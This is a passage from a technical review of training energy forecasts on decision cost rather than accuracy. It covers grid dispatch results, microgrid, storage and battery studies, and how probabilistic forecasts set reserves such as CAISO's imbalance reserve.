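Manoharan's baseline does use probabilistic forecasts, trained on the energy score. Training on cost instead lowered dispatch cost by 2.82% in Germany but made the energy score 18.5% worse. On the nine-zone European grid, the saving was 3.31% with today's renewable output and 5.19% with twice as much. Manoharan rechecked four of the results, allowing for correlation between neighbouring hours. This made the confidence intervals 1.9 to 2.7 times as wide, but all four still excluded zero.

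However, some of this gain may come from correcting a poor decision rule. With both kinds of model, the rule set the renewable output to rely on in each zone at the forecast mean minus one standard deviation, which is the 16% quantile of a normal distribution. In the simulation, a surplus costs 5 and a shortfall 80 per unit of energy. If relying on one more unit of renewable output also saves fuel worth m, the best quantile level is (5 + m)/85, which equals 16% only if m is about 8.5. For any other fuel cost, the rule makes a poor decision from a correct forecast, and cost-based training can compensate by distorting the mean and the standard deviation. A stronger baseline would optimise directly over the accuracy-trained scenarios.

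The rule also uses only each zone's mean and standard deviation, so it ignores dependence between zones. Manoharan first tried to measure the value of dependence with this setup but withdrew the attempt for that reason. The gains from cost-based training and from dependence therefore come from different experiments.

### Objections to training on cost

Each solar forecast in the microgrid study was tailored to one cost structure. The study produced two forecasts for the same panels on the same days, with an average error of 0.50 kW for the larger grid connection and 0.74 kW for the smaller one. The forecasts differ because the amount of power the grid can supply affects which bias works better. A company that upgraded its connection would need to retrain the model, even if the weather and panels stayed the same.

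A calibrated distribution remains useful when prices change, but a single forecast trained on the old penalties can become worse than an ordinary point forecast. Suppose the wind farm owner's output is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 MWh, and she pays penalties of £10 per MWh of surplus and £30 per MWh of shortfall. A model trained on those penalties would produce a bid of 25 MWh. If the two penalties then swap, that bid costs £875 on average, compared with £500 for bidding the mean. An owner with the full distribution could move to the 75% quantile, 75 MWh, and pay £375 on average.

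When Manoharan raised the shortfall price to 160, cost-based training still saved 2.76%, down from 3.31%. The comparison appears to use models trained for the new price, so it does not show how a model would perform if the price changed after training.

A national weather service or forecasting company supplies many users with different costs. A forecast that overstates load to protect a microgrid with a small connection would make a retailer buy too much energy. Within one grid company, the same forecast may guide reserves, maintenance and line loading. If the supplier tailored forecasts to each use, it would need a separate model for each, and the forecasts would contradict each other. If it instead issues the distribution it believes, each user can choose the quantile or scenarios they need.

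**Computing time and scale.** In Manoharan's experiments, decision-focused training took roughly 5 to 40 times as long as training for accuracy. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (Xu and Teng, 2026) lists nine earlier studies of neural network forecasts for power systems. None used a power network with more than 14 nodes, and four didn't include one. The paper's software handles a standard 118-node test network with a linked 24-hour schedule. It cut the time for one pass through the training data from about 39 minutes to under 10, with similar operating costs. Existing methods mostly require smooth, convex problems, so the on/off decisions in unit commitment have to be approximated.

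Cost-based training is therefore most attractive for a single user whose costs are stable and whose decision is too complicated for a standard score to reflect. That user can still keep a calibrated forecast to check the model and to fall back on when costs change.

### Storage and campus studies

In studies of storage, more detailed forecasts do not always improve results. The university campus that Beykirch studied benefited from using probability distributions of demand, but not from using joint distributions. For electricity prices, expected values were enough, which is consistent with theory for an operator who buys or sells a fixed amount in advance.

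*Quantifying the value of probabilistic forecasts* used almost two years of data from a Swedish plant that combines renewable generation with a battery. Probabilistic forecasts were worth more when the plant had a larger grid connection, but a deterministic model was better for some ratios of battery capacity to plant power.

The Swedish result differs from that of the Milan microgrid, where a smaller connection increased the benefit of cost-based training, because the two decisions are different. A forecast has value only when the user can still change a decision and the outcome of that decision matters. The Swedish plant sells energy in the day-ahead market, and a larger connection gives it more freedom to choose how much to sell. The microgrid needs its connection to keep customers supplied, so a smaller one makes forecast errors more dangerous.

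A battery can also absorb forecast errors before they reach the grid. *Probabilistic Day-Ahead Battery Scheduling based on Mixed Random Variables* (Pinter, Zahn and colleagues, 2025) studies how home batteries can manage deviations from forecast consumption. Suppose a household's forecast error in one hour follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 kW, and its battery can absorb errors of up to 1 kW in either direction. The household then draws exactly the planned amount from the grid about 68% of the time. A forecast of its grid exchange therefore has a spike of probability at the planned amount, and an evaluator would need the randomised PIT to check the forecast's calibration.

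### Forecasts in reserve sizing

Grid operators can use probabilistic forecasts without running a stochastic unit commitment. CAISO, for example, sets its imbalance reserve from the 10% and 90% quantiles of the net-load error.

Choosing how much reserve to buy is a newsvendor problem. If an extra megawatt of reserve costs r and each megawatt of shortage costs s, the operator should buy reserve until the chance of a shortage falls to r/s. The 90% quantile is therefore the cheapest choice when a shortage costs ten times as much as reserve. CAISO's original plan to use the 97.5% quantile would have been right if a shortage cost 40 times as much. In practice, the cost ratio varies with the hour and with what other reserves are available, so a fixed quantile only approximates the cheapest choice.

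CAISO estimates these quantiles for total net load, so it can size the reserve without a copula across hundreds of sites. But the total does not show where the reserve is needed, and capacity behind a congested line may not be deliverable.

Operators also adjust forecasts by hand. According to Xu and Teng, California's operators may adjust load forecasts to make more ramping capacity available, for example. This resembles decision-focused training, except that people choose the bias. An evaluator should score the unadjusted forecast, because otherwise a sensible safety margin will be counted as forecasting error.

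IEA Wind's *Value of forecasting* describes OPTSUN, a project funded by the US Department of Energy that developed and demonstrated ways to use probabilistic solar forecasts to operate power systems with a lot of solar power.

Dependence between hours will also matter for reserves as batteries provide more of them. A reserve requirement set to cover 90% of hours is too small in 2.4 hours a day on average. A 100 MW battery holding 100 MWh for reserve can deliver full power in three separate hours if it has time to recharge between them, but in three consecutive hours it runs out after the first. Hourly coverage is the same in both cases, so an operator relying on batteries would also need to check how often the forecast scenarios contain long runs of high net load.
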